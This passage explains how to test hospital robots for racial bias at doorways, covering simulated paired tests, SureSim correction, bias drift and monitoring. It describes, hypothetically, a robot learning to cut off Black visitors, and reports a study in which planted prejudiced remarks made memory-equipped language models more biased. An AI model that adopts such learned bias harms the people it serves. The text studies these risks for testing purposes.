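The results of a simulated test can depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for a robot to give way in 7,488 simulated runs, measuring each pedestrian's delay against a run with no robot. The researchers then gave the same pedestrians a deadline and changed nothing else. This reversed 8.6 percent of the comparisons between robot controllers on the robot's travel time, but 22.4 percent of those on the pedestrians' average delay. The pedestrians' habits came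 from a language model's answers and were not fitted to recordings of real people, so the percentages may not apply to a real corridor. Still, pedestrians' delay seems especially sensitive to assumptions about people, so a simulated paired test should include both hurried and unhurried visitors.

A small number of physical trials can correct a large simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) introduces a method called SureSim, which runs some scenes both in simulation and on the real robot. In simplified form, for the doorway:

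corrected gap = simulated gap in all scenes + (real gap − simulated gap) in the scenes run both ways

Suppose 5,000 simulated pairs give a gap of 6 percentage points. Researchers repeat 200 of the scenes with live testers and find a gap of 9 points, compared with 5 points in the simulations of those same scenes. The corrected gap is 6 + (9 − 5), or 10 points.

In tests with robot arms, SureSim reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20 to 25 percent. The reduction depends on how well the simulator predicts results in individual scenes. If real and simulated results vary equally, this simple correction is more precise than physical trials alone only when the two sets of results correlate above 0.5. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that control physical systems, notes that SureSim's added simulations did not improve precision when the correlation was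 low. A hospital whose simulator predicts real results poorly should therefore spend its money on testers instead of simulations.

### Robots that change after the test

A test of a single meeting at a door also understates what a regular visitor experiences. Suppose the robot stops 10 percent of white visitors and 15 percent of Black visitors at each door. If meetings are independent, a white visitor who meets the robot at five doors has a 41 percent chance of being stopped at least once and a Black visitor has a 56 percent chance, so the gap grows from 5 percentage points at one door to nearly 15 across five.

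The gap can grow further if the robot learns from the people it meets. Some Black visitors may start to hang back after it cuts them off. The robot could then learn to expect Black visitors to give way, and go first more often. If a two-point gap grew by 10% each week, it would exceed six points after 12 weeks. *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* (2023), a paper on human-robot interaction, points out that a robot learns more about people it meets more often. It may therefore also serve wheelchair users worse if it rarely meets them, even if no one has shown it a bad example.

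Language models with long-term memory can pick up prejudice from their users. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, put six models through 100 exchanges each and added prejudiced remarks to as many as 30 percent of the users' questions. Every 20 exchanges, they had the models make matched decisions about people from different groups, scored from 0 to 100. By the 80th exchange, the standard deviation of the groups' average scores had risen by 5.65 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 with one memory system, compared with 0.72 for Claude Haiku 3 with the same system. Remarks about one characteristic often increased bias on others too. Because the researchers planted the prejudice, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often ordinary users would cause it.

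At each check for change, the model could read its memory but not add to it, so it learned nothing from the test. Hospital researchers can similarly keep the robot from learning from the test by copying its software and memory every month, running the same doorway pairs on the copy, and then deleting the copy.

Replacing the model can change the result much faster than learning does. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023 favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no significant gap. If a hospital had corrected for the first model's bias and kept the correction when it switched to the second, it would have increased the second model's bias toward Black names.

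A test result therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt, detector and settings, and researchers should record all of them. After any change, they can rerun the text and recorded-image tests overnight, and repeat the physical test if the results differ. They should also retest when no update has been announced, because a supplier that hosts the robot's model could adjust its instructions to the model without telling the hospital. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI made such adjustments.

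Showing that an update has changed the gap takes more data than finding the gap. In the example where 469 pairs could detect a five-point gap, detecting a five-point change in that gap between two versions takes about 940 pairs per version. Reusing the same scenes lowers that number, because the scenes' peculiarities partly cancel out. But researchers should keep some scenes secret so that a developer can't adjust the robot to pass them.

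### Monitoring robots at work

A hospital can also watch what its robots do to real visitors. Monitoring avoids most of the problems of artificial scenes, but loses the matching that makes a paired test informative:

| | Paired test | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| People | Matched testers, or edited and simulated figures | Everyone the robot meets |
| Scenes | Those the researchers chose | Those that occur, including rare ones |
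| Meaning of a gap | The group signal changed the robot's action | The groups fared differently, for whatever reason |
| Timing | Possible before the robot enters service | Only after people have met it |
| Sensitive data | Little, from testers who agreed | Group membership of patients, visitors and staff |

Suppose the robot waits for 90 percent of visitors by day and 60 percent in the evening, regardless of race. If 80 percent of white visitors and 50 percent of Black visitors come by day, the robot waits for 84 percent of white visitors and 75 percent of Black visitors overall. Monitoring would show a nine-point gap even though the robot treats both groups alike at any given time of day. Comparing visitors within each period removes the gap, but researchers can adjust only for factors they have recorded. The overall gap still matters because Black visitors have to stop for the robot more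 often, and a paired test would miss this disparate impact.

The need for group data is the main practical obstacle. If a hospital uses software to guess people's group from video, and the software mislabels 15 percent of each of two equally large groups, the measured gap shrinks to 70 percent of the true one. Eloundou and colleagues limited the privacy risk in their chat study by removing personal details, having a language model compare the replies, and publishing only totals from private conversations. The model agreed well with human raters on gender but less well on race, so a hospital that automates its monitoring would have to check the software separately for each characteristic. To protect privacy, the hospital could also delete the video once it has extracted the delay, the door and the time.

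Monitoring is most useful when researchers have already made a forecast. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the figures from real use, then measured both in the same way. Most predictions were within a factor of about five of the observed figures, but one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. They traced most of that error to differences between the test software and the real system, which they would not have found from the test alone.

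A hospital could likewise compare a paired test's prediction with what monitoring finds. If the test predicts that the robot will stop Black visitors five percentage points more often and monitoring finds a gap of 12 points, researchers can take recorded encounters from the doors and hours with the widest gap and replay them as matched pairs. If the robot treats both versions alike, the extra seven points probably come from something that differs between the groups of visitors, such as how fast they walk or when they arrive. If it treats them differently, the original test left out the scenes that produce the extra gap.
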